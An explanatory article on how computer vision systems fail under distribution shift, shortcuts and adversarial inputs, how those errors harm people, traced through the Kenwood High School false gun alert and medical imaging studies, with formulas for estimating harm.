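# How failures of computer vision systems harm people, and how that harm is assessed

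## What a robustness failure is, and whom it reaches

Computer vision is artificial intelligence that extracts information from photographs, scans and video. Radiologists use it to look for tumours, police officers to search a database for a face, drivers to keep a car in its lane, and blind people to hear a description of whatever their phone is pointing at. Most of these systems do well on the images their developers tested them on, but many do worse on other images, sometimes much worse, and people then act on the wrong answers.

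A robustness failure is an error caused by a change in the input, when the change should not have altered the answer or the system should have recognised that it could not handle the input. It is a robustness failure when a program labels an upright chair correctly but mislabels the same chair lying on its side. It is also one when a program fluently describes a photograph taken with a thumb over the lens, instead of reporting that the picture shows nothing usable.

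### What a vision model learns, and what its test measures

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. An image classifier is a function that turns such a grid into a score for each possible answer, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers feed in an image that a person has labelled, say "dog", compare the scores with the label, and adjust every weight slightly to raise the score for "dog". They repeat this many times over a whole collection of labelled images. Training settles on whatever pattern in the numbers separates the dog pictures from the rest, without anyone specifying what a dog looks like.

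To check that the model has done more than memorise its training images, developers measure its accuracy on labelled images kept out of training. The accuracy figures that companies and researchers publish usually come from this held-out test. If the held-out images come from the same source as the training images, the model's error on them estimates its error on further images from that source, but not on images from a different source. With 10,000 test images, the estimate can be off by about one percentage point either way by chance.

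The source of the images does not have to change much for accuracy to fall. ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into a thousand categories, was the field's standard test for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt its test set by following the original procedure. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site, uploaded in a similar period, and gave the same instructions to the crowd workers who checked the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tried, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. A year earlier, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had done the same with a smaller collection and found drops of 4 to 10 points.

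A small difference in how people picked the photographs, which the researchers had worked hard to avoid, lowered the scores by about eleven points. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the original scores came back almost exactly. Years of tuning the models to the old test do not seem to explain the drop. If they did, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. The ranking of the models also hardly changed.

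### Distribution shift

The joint probability distribution P(x, y) describes how often each pair of image x and correct label y occurs among the images a system might receive. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in training and testing. Sometimes only the images change. Fog alters photographs of a road but not what counts as a pedestrian, so P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. The frequency of labels can change too. For example, a disease present in one in ten training scans may be present in one in a thousand at a screening clinic.

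Robustness failures often have mundane causes. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists lighting, ageing or replaced sensors, changes in how people record the data, and driving footage with too few night scenes. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) points to new clinics with other scanners and protocols, and to disease variants missing from the training images. A system can also fail on an unfamiliar population, if the training photographs mostly show people of one age or skin tone, or after a change in procedure, as when staff start photographing patients lying down.

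*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes two test sets that isolate the effects of camera settings and lighting. Each contains repeated photographs of the same pictures, displayed on a monitor in one set and printed on paper in the other, taken under varied lighting and with 27 combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, ran 44 classifiers on these photographs and grouped the conditions by average accuracy, labeling those below 20% "extreme". Some of the extreme conditions presumably ruin the photograph for a human viewer too, and in those cases the right output would have been a refusal to classify it.

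### Shortcuts

Shift does the most damage when the model has learned the wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy dropped to that of random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned their positions.

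At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A held-out test from the same source, however large, cannot tell these rules apart, because all three give the right answer on every image. A shortcut is a rule that passes this ordinary test but fails on images unlike those in the test. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case, a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

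### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an image or object that someone has deliberately made to cause a wrong output. The classic laboratory example is an ordinary photograph with a distortion too small for a person to notice. Fog can also cause errors, but it is not adversarial because nobody creates it for that purpose.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to everyday corruption and adversarial robustness with separate formulas. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Robustness to everyday corruption is the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over corruptions c such as blur or snow, each weighted by how often it occurs. Adversarial robustness is the minimum of P(f(x + d) = y) over all distortions d smaller than a fixed limit. The second formula uses the minimum because an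 attacker can search for the worst distortion, whereas blur and snow occur regardless of how the system handles them.

An assessor can use weather records to estimate roughly how often a car will meet snow, but no record gives the frequency of an attack, which depends on who stands to gain from a wrong output and how hard it is for them to cause one. Unlike weather, attackers can also adapt when engineers fix the system. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted as early as 2019 that new defences often fell quickly to new attacks.

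### Thresholds and silent failures

Most vision systems produce a score and report a match or a finding when the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. Suppose a camera on the back of a lorry should sound an alarm when a person is standing behind the lorry, and it receives these four pictures.

| Picture | Score for "person" | Threshold at 0.8 | Threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in daylight | 0.95 | alarm, correct | alarm, correct |
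| Person in heavy rain | 0.55 | no alarm, false negative | alarm, correct |
| Coat on a hook | 0.60 | no alarm, correct | alarm, false positive |
| Empty yard | 0.05 | no alarm, correct | no alarm, correct |

A false positive is a detection of something that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to detect something that is. No threshold classifies all four pictures correctly, because the coat scores higher than the person in the rain. Whoever sets the threshold must therefore choose between risking a startled driver and risking an injured pedestrian. An engineer who tuned it on dry days would have had no reason to think 0.8 was a bad choice.

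Many systems also answer only when their confidence reaches a threshold. Below it, the system abstains and passes the case to a person. This works only as long as right answers score higher than wrong ones. Wei and colleagues give a two-image example with the threshold at 0.8. At first the classifier labels both images correctly, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, so it answers on the first and abstains on the second. In one outcome they consider, disturbing the images lowers the confidence on the first to 0.6, though its label is still right, and gives the second a wrong label with confidence 0.8. The system then sends the correctly labeled image to a person and issues the wrong answer without review.

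An error of that kind is a silent failure because it comes with no warning that the system is unsure or cannot see. A loud failure gives the user some reason for doubt, such as an error message, a "camera blocked" light, or an answer too absurd to believe. Loud failures can still hurt people, but somebody has a chance to step in.

Bungert and colleagues compared nine ways of computing confidence on four kinds of biomedical image, and none reliably prevented silent failures. The results were most striking for skin lesions. The researchers ranked the cases by confidence, discarded the least confident one by one, and averaged the error rates of the remaining cases. With the simplest score, the average was about 0.5% on familiar kinds of lesion and 49% on subtypes kept out of the training data, so filtering by confidence was almost useless there.

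*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives part of the explanation for silent failures. The standard confidence score is a single number, the probability that the model assigns to its top answer, but one widely used model describes each image internally with 768 numbers. Around any given image, the score responds to change in only one of those 768 directions, so an image can differ greatly from the training images in the other 767 while the confidence barely changes. Shin and Kim add a second signal, the distance between the new image's internal description and those of training images with the same predicted label. Their combined score ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as plain confidence in nearly all of 385 tests on shifted data, with the largest gains on naturally occurring shifts. This makes silent failures rarer but does not eliminate them.

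### Users and affected people

A user is someone who acts on the system's output, such as the lorry driver, a nurse reading a flagged scan, or a blind person listening to a description. An affected person is anyone whose life the output changes, even if they have never used or heard of the system. Examples include the pedestrian behind the lorry and a man whose photograph comes up in a police face search. One person can be both, such as a blind person listening to a description of their own medicine bottle.

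The distinction matters because errors harm some people more than others. In the lorry example, a false positive delays the driver by a few seconds, but a false negative may cause the pedestrian to lose a leg. The driver may also know about a failure when the pedestrian does not, because the "camera blocked" light is on the dashboard. Asking only users about a system's errors will therefore miss much of the harm.

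### From the first tests to the large models

Systematic tests of image classifiers on shifted images date mostly from 2018 to 2020. They include the rebuilt test sets and Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of everyday damage, such as sensor noise, motion blur, frost on the lens and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu and colleagues (2019) photographed objects against random backgrounds and from random angles, and classifiers' performance dropped by 40 to 45% compared with other benchmarks.

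In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses 14 points between them, compared with 5 for the first. The researchers therefore fitted a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and credited a model only with accuracy above the curve. By that measure, most techniques for making models robust did not help against natural shifts, and resistance to artificial image damage rarely carried over to them. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it still left most of the accuracy gap.

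Developers took that route, and their models now mostly do well on the old tests. Meta's image model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scores 88.2% on the 113 ObjectNet categories that overlap with ImageNet, against 85.4% on ImageNet, where it has to choose among a thousand categories. It still scores about five points lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test than on the original, roughly half the drop that the best model showed in 2019. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from homes around the world, it scores only 62.3%, the best result in the comparison.

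Part of the progress comes from models having already seen images like those in the tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training collections scraped from the web contain blurry, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so the distortions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to these models. They designed six distortions too odd to be common online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and tested 58 models and 19 people on them. The best models matched or beat the best human participants, which would have been very surprising in 2018. Yet one strong model's accuracy fell from 99.8% on clean pictures to between 24.6% and 88.2%, depending on the distortion. After training on the distortions, it scored between 67.4% and 97.8%, so the distorted pictures had contained useful information that the model missed at first. Models and people also tended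 to make mistakes on different images, which makes it harder for a user to guess where a model will go wrong.

Broad training data seems to help a model only with the kinds of image the data includes. *Comparative Vision Science*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises experiments in which researchers trained models on controlled kinds of image, such as natural photographs or sketches. They found that more images did not make up for missing the relevant kind.

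The newest systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Most of their benchmarks still consist of everyday photographs and short English captions, according to the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), so the old problem of testing on familiar images has recurred. Damaged images can also make these models fail silently. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which the answer stayed the same while the probability the model assigned to it fell, and others in which the model became overconfident in a wrong answer.

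Vision-language models have unexpected weak spots. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, on describing scientific figures. Rotating the figure lowered scores by 19.4 points on average, while adding noise barely lowered them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested openly available models on 133 kinds and strengths of alteration. On the more visual of its two question sets, heavy darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points, while a light blur, like a view through frosted glass, lowered them by about 8. A person comparing the two pictures would probably expect the darkening to do more harm. Some resampling and stretching operations lowered scores by up to 34 points, and turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at full strength.

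## Tracing a wrong output to the person it harms

A drop in accuracy does not by itself show that anyone is harmed. A photo app can mislabel thousands of holiday pictures without harming their owners, while one wrong alert from a school security camera can bring armed police. To trace errors to the people they harm, an assessor starts by listing the people the system can affect, the conditions it will operate in, and the errors it can make in each condition.

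Software that searches a school's camera footage for guns sends alerts to its users, such as security staff, principals and police officers. An assessor who lists only these users leaves out almost everyone who could get hurt, including the pupil in front of the camera, friends standing beside that pupil, and children in a corridor where the software misses a real gun. Conditions that can cause false positives or false negatives include dusk, glare, rain on the lens, a camera mounted too far away, and harmless objects that resemble a gun from some angles.

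The assessor then traces each error through the input, the output, the action a person or machine takes, the consequence, and the chance for someone to notice or undo the error.

| Link | A false positive | A false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Shiny object in a pupil's hand at dusk | Real gun, half hidden, far from the camera |
| Output | "Gun", with a score above the threshold | Nothing |
| Action | Staff dismiss the alert or call the police | Nobody acts, because nobody receives an alert |
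| Consequence | Police detain the pupil at gunpoint | People in the building lose their early warning |
| Chance to notice or undo | Someone looks at the picture before police arrive | Someone happens to see the gun |

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at pupils outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a gun detector misidentified a bag of crisps as a weapon. The case is unusually easy to trace because the school system and the police published a timeline, a state watchdog investigated, and four pupils sued on 17 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

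Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice and had a bag of Doritos. The county's schools use an Omnilert program that searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects resembling firearms. An Omnilert spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it caused the program to detect a gun by mistake. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education attributed the error to his hand. According to The Banner, its investigators described an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle, near the hip or pocket. Both explanations may be right, but someone would have to film the same bag and hand in different light and from other angles to be sure.

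The software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to the pupils' complaint, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image, judged that it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it at 7:04 p.m. Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department.

The joint timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) covers the next 19 minutes. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because school hours were over. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

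The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to reach the safety staff and the police had told her the grounds were clear.

The information she passed on also matters. The complaint alleges that she sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, which he forwarded to the police. The screenshot would not have shown that the alert was cancelled. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, adds that she acknowledged in her message that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, that doubt did not reach the officers who arrived, because they were responding to a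 report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that at least six police cars came, that many of the officers had their guns out, and that they made all four boys kneel before handcuffing and searching them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports instead that police detained all four but searched only one. The police found no gun.

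Several people could still have stopped the police response after 7:06. The principal could have waited for an answer from the safety office, which is responsible for deciding whether to call the police. The resource officer or a dispatcher could have asked that office whether the alert was still active. Ten people in the police department had received the original alert, and any of them who knew of the cancellation could have told the precinct. The officers could also have looked at the picture. Kelleher reports in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that their lawyer says all of them had photographs of a boy holding a bag of crisps. The complaint alleges that the responding officers did not review the image before drawing their guns.

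The school system responded mainly with retraining and reminders. The inspector general also recommended that it review how many people receive alerts, and that staff read them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages. The pupils' lawyers go further in *Omnilert* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law). They want cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. That seems the stronger fix, because it would work even after a principal had missed a message and a resource officer had forwarded a screenshot. Training has to work every evening in all 165 county schools, and the inspector general could not confirm that the original training had taken place, because nobody supplied attendance records.

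### Why human review did not stop it

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, including this one. They list the lack of human confirmation before the armed response as a contributing failure. But according to the official timeline, Omnilert's staff reviewed the alert, and then three officials reviewed it and reached the right answer within two minutes. An assessor who relied on the classification would recommend adding a reviewer to a system that already had two rounds of review.

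The problem was that the alert reached principals and police officers at the same time as the reviewers, so 15 people already had the picture when the alert was cancelled. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Its security director told The Banner that the district had not had any false positives. He also described contacting parents about children with toy weapons, so he was probably not counting those alerts as errors.

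Adding reviewers makes the system safer if each has to approve an alert before it goes further. Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes one false alert in ten. Two reviewers in sequence would pass one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent, and somewhat more in practice, since both see the same misleading picture. But if each person can call the police alone, adding people makes the system more dangerous. If each of 15 recipients wrongly acted on one cancelled alert in 100,000, somebody would do so about once in every 6,700 cancelled alerts. Reviewers may also trust the machine over their own eyes, which psychologists call automation bias.

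Human reviewers can't catch a gun that the software misses, because they see only what it flags. In January 2025 a 17-year-old killed a 16-year-old pupil, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's software was in use. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that a pupil injured in the attack has sued. The suit alleges that the system was running but did not detect the handgun before the first shots, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit detection.

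Omnilert told WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that it alerts people to anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. The argument is reasonable, and it involves the same trade-off as the alarm on the lorry. But a low threshold for raising alarms is safe only if the people who receive false alarms handle them safely, and Omnilert's customers make their own arrangements for handling them.

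### Estimating how many people the errors harm

A rough estimate of the harm multiplies four numbers:

people harmed = uses × share of uses in the failing condition × error rate in that condition × share of errors acted on

A hypothetical system processes 10,000 images a day, 2% of them (200) in poor light. If it gets 10% of those wrong, it makes 20 errors, and if someone acts on 5% of the errors, it harms one person a day. Halving any of the four numbers would halve the harm, but the cost depends on which number is halved.

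| Number to halve | From | To | How an operator might do it | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 10,000 | 5,000 | Run the system at fewer sites | No detection at the other sites |
| Share in poor light | 2% | 1% | Install lamps | Money, and glare in new places |
| Error rate in poor light | 10% | 5% | Retrain on dark images, or raise the threshold | A higher threshold misses more real cases |
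| Share of errors acted on | 5% | 2.5% | Require a trained reviewer's approval | A slower response to real cases |

Halving all four numbers would reduce the harm to one person every 16 days if changing one didn't affect the others. But staff who rarely see an error may check less carefully, so a lower error rate could raise the share of errors they act on.

The estimate is also very sensitive to bad guesses. If each of the three percentages could be half or double the assumed value, the result ranges from one person every eight days to eight people a day. An assessor should therefore measure the least certain percentage first.

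The calculation needs a separate line for each condition. Suppose the same hypothetical system gets only 0.1% of its images wrong in good light, or about 10 of the remaining 9,800. It then makes about 30 errors in 10,000 images, and its developer can truthfully advertise 99.7% accuracy, although two-thirds of the errors come from the 2% of images taken in poor light. The full formula adds up the conditions and allows for errors that harm several people at once:

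H = Σ N × p(c) × e(c) × a(c) × k(c)

H is the number of people harmed and N is the number of uses. For each condition c, p is the share of uses, e is the error rate, a is the share of errors acted on, and k is the number of people each of those errors harms. At Kenwood, k was 4 because Allen's friends were standing next to him.

The real figures for Baltimore County are incomplete, but they show that screening the software's detections limited the harm. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. If both figures held throughout, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools and fewer than four warranted a call to the police. The lawsuit treats the rest of the alerts as false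 positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

One of the pupils' lawyers told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. That would be about 8,800 over two years. If the Kenwood alert was the only one that led armed police to detain anybody, staff wrongly acted on roughly 0.01% of the errors. Pupils' safety depended almost entirely on people dismissing false alerts, and after one lapse police made four teenagers kneel.

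Estimating missed guns is a separate calculation that starts from the number of guns that pass in front of the cameras. That number is small and mostly unknown, and a school whose detector has never missed a gun may never have had one on the premises.

### Severity and reversibility

The formula counts a person who waits a minute for a guard the same as a person shot by police. Averaging severity scores does not solve this problem. If a short delay scores 1 and a death scores 1,000, a system that delays 999 people and kills one has an average severity of about 2, the same as a system that delays everyone a little longer and kills nobody. An assessor should therefore record how many people suffer each level of harm, and list the worst level separately even when the expected number of people harmed at that level is far below one.

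Reversibility needs its own entry because a more severe harm can be easier to reverse. Being handcuffed at gunpoint is severe, but the police can remove the handcuffs within minutes. A rumour that a pupil brought a gun to school is milder, but it may be impossible to withdraw, and the Kenwood pupils say that such rumours spread. Errors also become harder to undo as they move along the chain. At 7:06 p.m. the alert could easily be cancelled. Once the police cars were on their way, someone would have had to radio the officers, and after the officers had drawn their guns, nobody could undo the fright.

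An assessment made soon after an incident can miss how long the harm lasts. Just after the incident, Allen told The Banner that he was still comfortable going to school but would stay indoors after practice. A month later, his grandfather told The Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. In November 2026, the pupils' lawyer described flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety.

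The file should also record the worst outcome that could credibly have followed. At Kenwood, the police could have shot a teenager, and according to the pupils' lawyers, one officer told the teenagers it was a good thing they had not run. People judge such possibilities differently. When two of Jiao and colleagues' coders independently marked which incidents had a plausible worst case, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An assessor should write down both the verdict and the reasoning so that others can challenge it.

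### Published ways of classifying harm

A standard list of harms can help an assessor notice kinds they would otherwise overlook. In 2023, Shelby and colleagues published a widely used taxonomy that sorts sociotechnical harms into five groups. Sociotechnical harms arise from a technology together with the people and institutions around it. Representational harms demean or stereotype people, as when a photo program attaches an insulting label to someone's face. Allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms fall on people for whom a system works worse than it does for others. Interpersonal harms include losses of privacy, control and wellbeing. The last group covers damage to society at large.

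For vision systems, the quality-of-service group is especially useful because it covers failures that involve no accident and that nobody would report as an incident. It also prompts an assessor to ask whether false alarms fall more often on some pupils. Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no racial bias. The Banner reports that the software does not consider race or gender and analyzes only moving objects. But a program with no information about race can still make more mistakes on some people than on others. Comparing false alarms by group would show whether this one does.

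Shelby and colleagues' categories describe the kind of harm but not how it came about. An assessor could file the Kenwood detention under loss of control or loss of wellbeing, but the school system could not tell from either label whether to change the cameras, the text messages or the dispatch procedure.

The taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts more weight on the connection to the AI system. Annotators use it with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), an event counts as an AI harm under this taxonomy only if there is an entity that suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link to that system's behaviour.

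Requiring a direct link excludes events in which AI was only incidentally present, but people can disagree about what counts as direct. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has an AI-generated entry on Kenwood, *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), which states that the false alert "directly led" to the handcuffing. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, Omnilert said its involvement ended once its system showed the event as resolved. Both positions have some merit, because nobody would have called the police without the alert, and the alert would have ended at 7:06 without the principal's message. A direct link is even harder to establish when a system misses a gun, because the system produces no output and another person fires the shots.

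Databases built on reports also cannot include failures that nobody noticed. Even for events in the AI Incident Database, Krawczyk and colleagues found that annotators fill in the taxonomy fields inconsistently and that most reports contain only basic details. A search for a particular kind of vision failure will therefore probably miss many cases, and the number of recorded incidents is a poor measure of how often such failures happen.

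Jiao and colleagues drew their broad categories partly from Shelby and colleagues, then added a code for what went wrong. Each incident gets one harm to an individual, one harm to the wider population, and one main failure. For Kenwood they chose loss of rights and freedoms, erosion of due process, and a general robustness and reliability failure. Recording the failure with the harm gives an assessor something to act on, but allowing only one code of each kind leaves out a lot of information. Allen's loss of liberty is recorded, but his distress is not. The main failure is recorded as the model's error, although the researchers call that error "ordinary" and blame the severity on the escalation procedure. Across all their incidents, harm occurred more often alongside failures of deployment, governance and misuse than alongside defects in the model. That pattern is tentative because their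 coders' agreement on failures was 0.67, below the usual standard of 0.80 for firm conclusions.

Both the OECD's entry and Jiao and colleagues' summary describe a single handcuffed pupil, probably because early press reports concentrated on Allen. The other three teenagers did not have the object that set off the alert. Police detained them because they were sitting near someone who did.

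## Measuring errors where the system is used: medical imaging

The number of people a system harms depends on its error rate in each condition, but developers usually publish one error rate for all conditions together. That figure is an average, weighted by how common each condition is:

E = Σ p(c) × e(c)

Suppose a hospital takes 98% of its X-rays on fixed machines, where the model has a 1% error rate, and 2% on a portable machine, where it has a 20% error rate. The overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%. A buyer told only that the model is 98.6% accurate would not know that it gets about one in five portable X-rays wrong.

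If the error rate on the portable machine doubled from 20% to 40%, the overall rate would rise only to 1.78%, which is easy to attribute to chance. But if the portable rate stayed at 20% and the hospital started using portable machines for half its patients, the overall rate would rise to 10.5% without any change in the model. The published figure therefore applies only to hospitals with the same mix of conditions as the test.

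Errors on rare types of image are also hard to count. A test on 1,000 of this hospital's X-rays would include about 20 portable ones, with about four errors among them, but chance could easily make that two or seven.

### A model that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that learned to identify hospitals. The experiment used 158,323 existing chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, but on only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

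The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The pooled AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two training hospitals. Tested on each separately, the same network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Unlike an average error rate, a pooled AUC can fall outside the range of the separate results. Here it exceeded both because, in about 73% of the pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in the pooled images, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the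 hospital. A network trained to identify the hospital did so for more than 99.9% of the images from either place. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

To check the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied between sets. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well on Indiana's images as on the training hospitals'. When it was roughly ten times as common at one of them, the network's performance improved on the training hospitals' images but not on Indiana's.

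Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the size of the drop there is uncertain, and the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The experiment affected no patients because no doctor saw the network's output.

### Photographs the system refused

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose reply could take up to ten weeks. A Google model identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the model.

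Google had designed the model to abstain when a photograph fell below a certain quality, which was a sensible precaution. But nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs they believed showed a healthy eye. Several clinics also had slow internet, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours, with people waiting since 6 a.m.

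Accuracy measured only on the photographs a model accepts leaves out the ones it rejects. If a model rejects 20 of every 100 photographs and is right on 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for 72 of the 100.

This failure was easy to notice, but Beede (2020) acknowledges in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that it still led to travel, missed work and worry for patients. The team then changed the study's rules so that an eye specialist first reviewed a rejected photograph alongside the patient's records. It is harder to say whether the original rule left patients worse off than the old system, which was slow but did not send anyone to another clinic just because a photograph was dark.

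Regional specialists checked every image in a larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which analysed 7,651 patients. The model's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but that total combines suspected disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how many people had to travel because their images were ungradable.

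### Different machines, same threshold

Newer products are trained on far more varied images, but a change of equipment can still affect their performance. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial breast-cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms that a Swiss screening programme took in 2022 and 2023. The product gives each examination a score from 0 to 100. According to an executive at its maker, iCAD, the company trained it on about 6 million images from over 100 screening sites, mostly taken on Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The Swiss programme also used Philips machines, which the product was licensed for too.

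The researchers first chose the single threshold that worked best across all the machines, a score of 23. The results include 115 cancers that the programme's radiologists had found and 15 that were discovered within a year of a mammogram.

| Machine | Cancers | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 67 | 90.5% | 76.9% | 83.7% |
| GE | 21 | 19 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 84.0% |
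| Philips | 35 | 23 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 80.5% |
| All | 130 | 109 | 83.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women that it does not flag. Their average, a common measure called balanced accuracy, is only about three points lower for Philips than for Siemens, although the detector missed a third of the cancers on the Philips machines and about a tenth on the others. It gave Philips images much lower scores, with a median of 3 against 10 for Siemens, so fewer women with cancer and fewer healthy women reached the threshold, which lowered sensitivity but raised specificity.

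Using a separate threshold for each machine (16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens) raised sensitivity on Philips to 77.1%. That was still well below the figures for the other machines, and it probably overstates the product's performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same images they used to test them. They suggest that a programme might have to stop using the AI on some machines.

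These figures also leave out images that the product could not read. One site's machine was incompatible with the product until September 2023, which excluded 4,256 of the original 28,016 examinations. Technical problems excluded another 485.

These misses harmed no women, because the researchers simulated the AI's decisions on past examinations that radiologists had already read. The programme and its radiologists had not known how much the scores differed between machines. A radiologist who used the product without knowing this could take a low score on a Philips image as reassurance.

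### A threshold that had gone out of date

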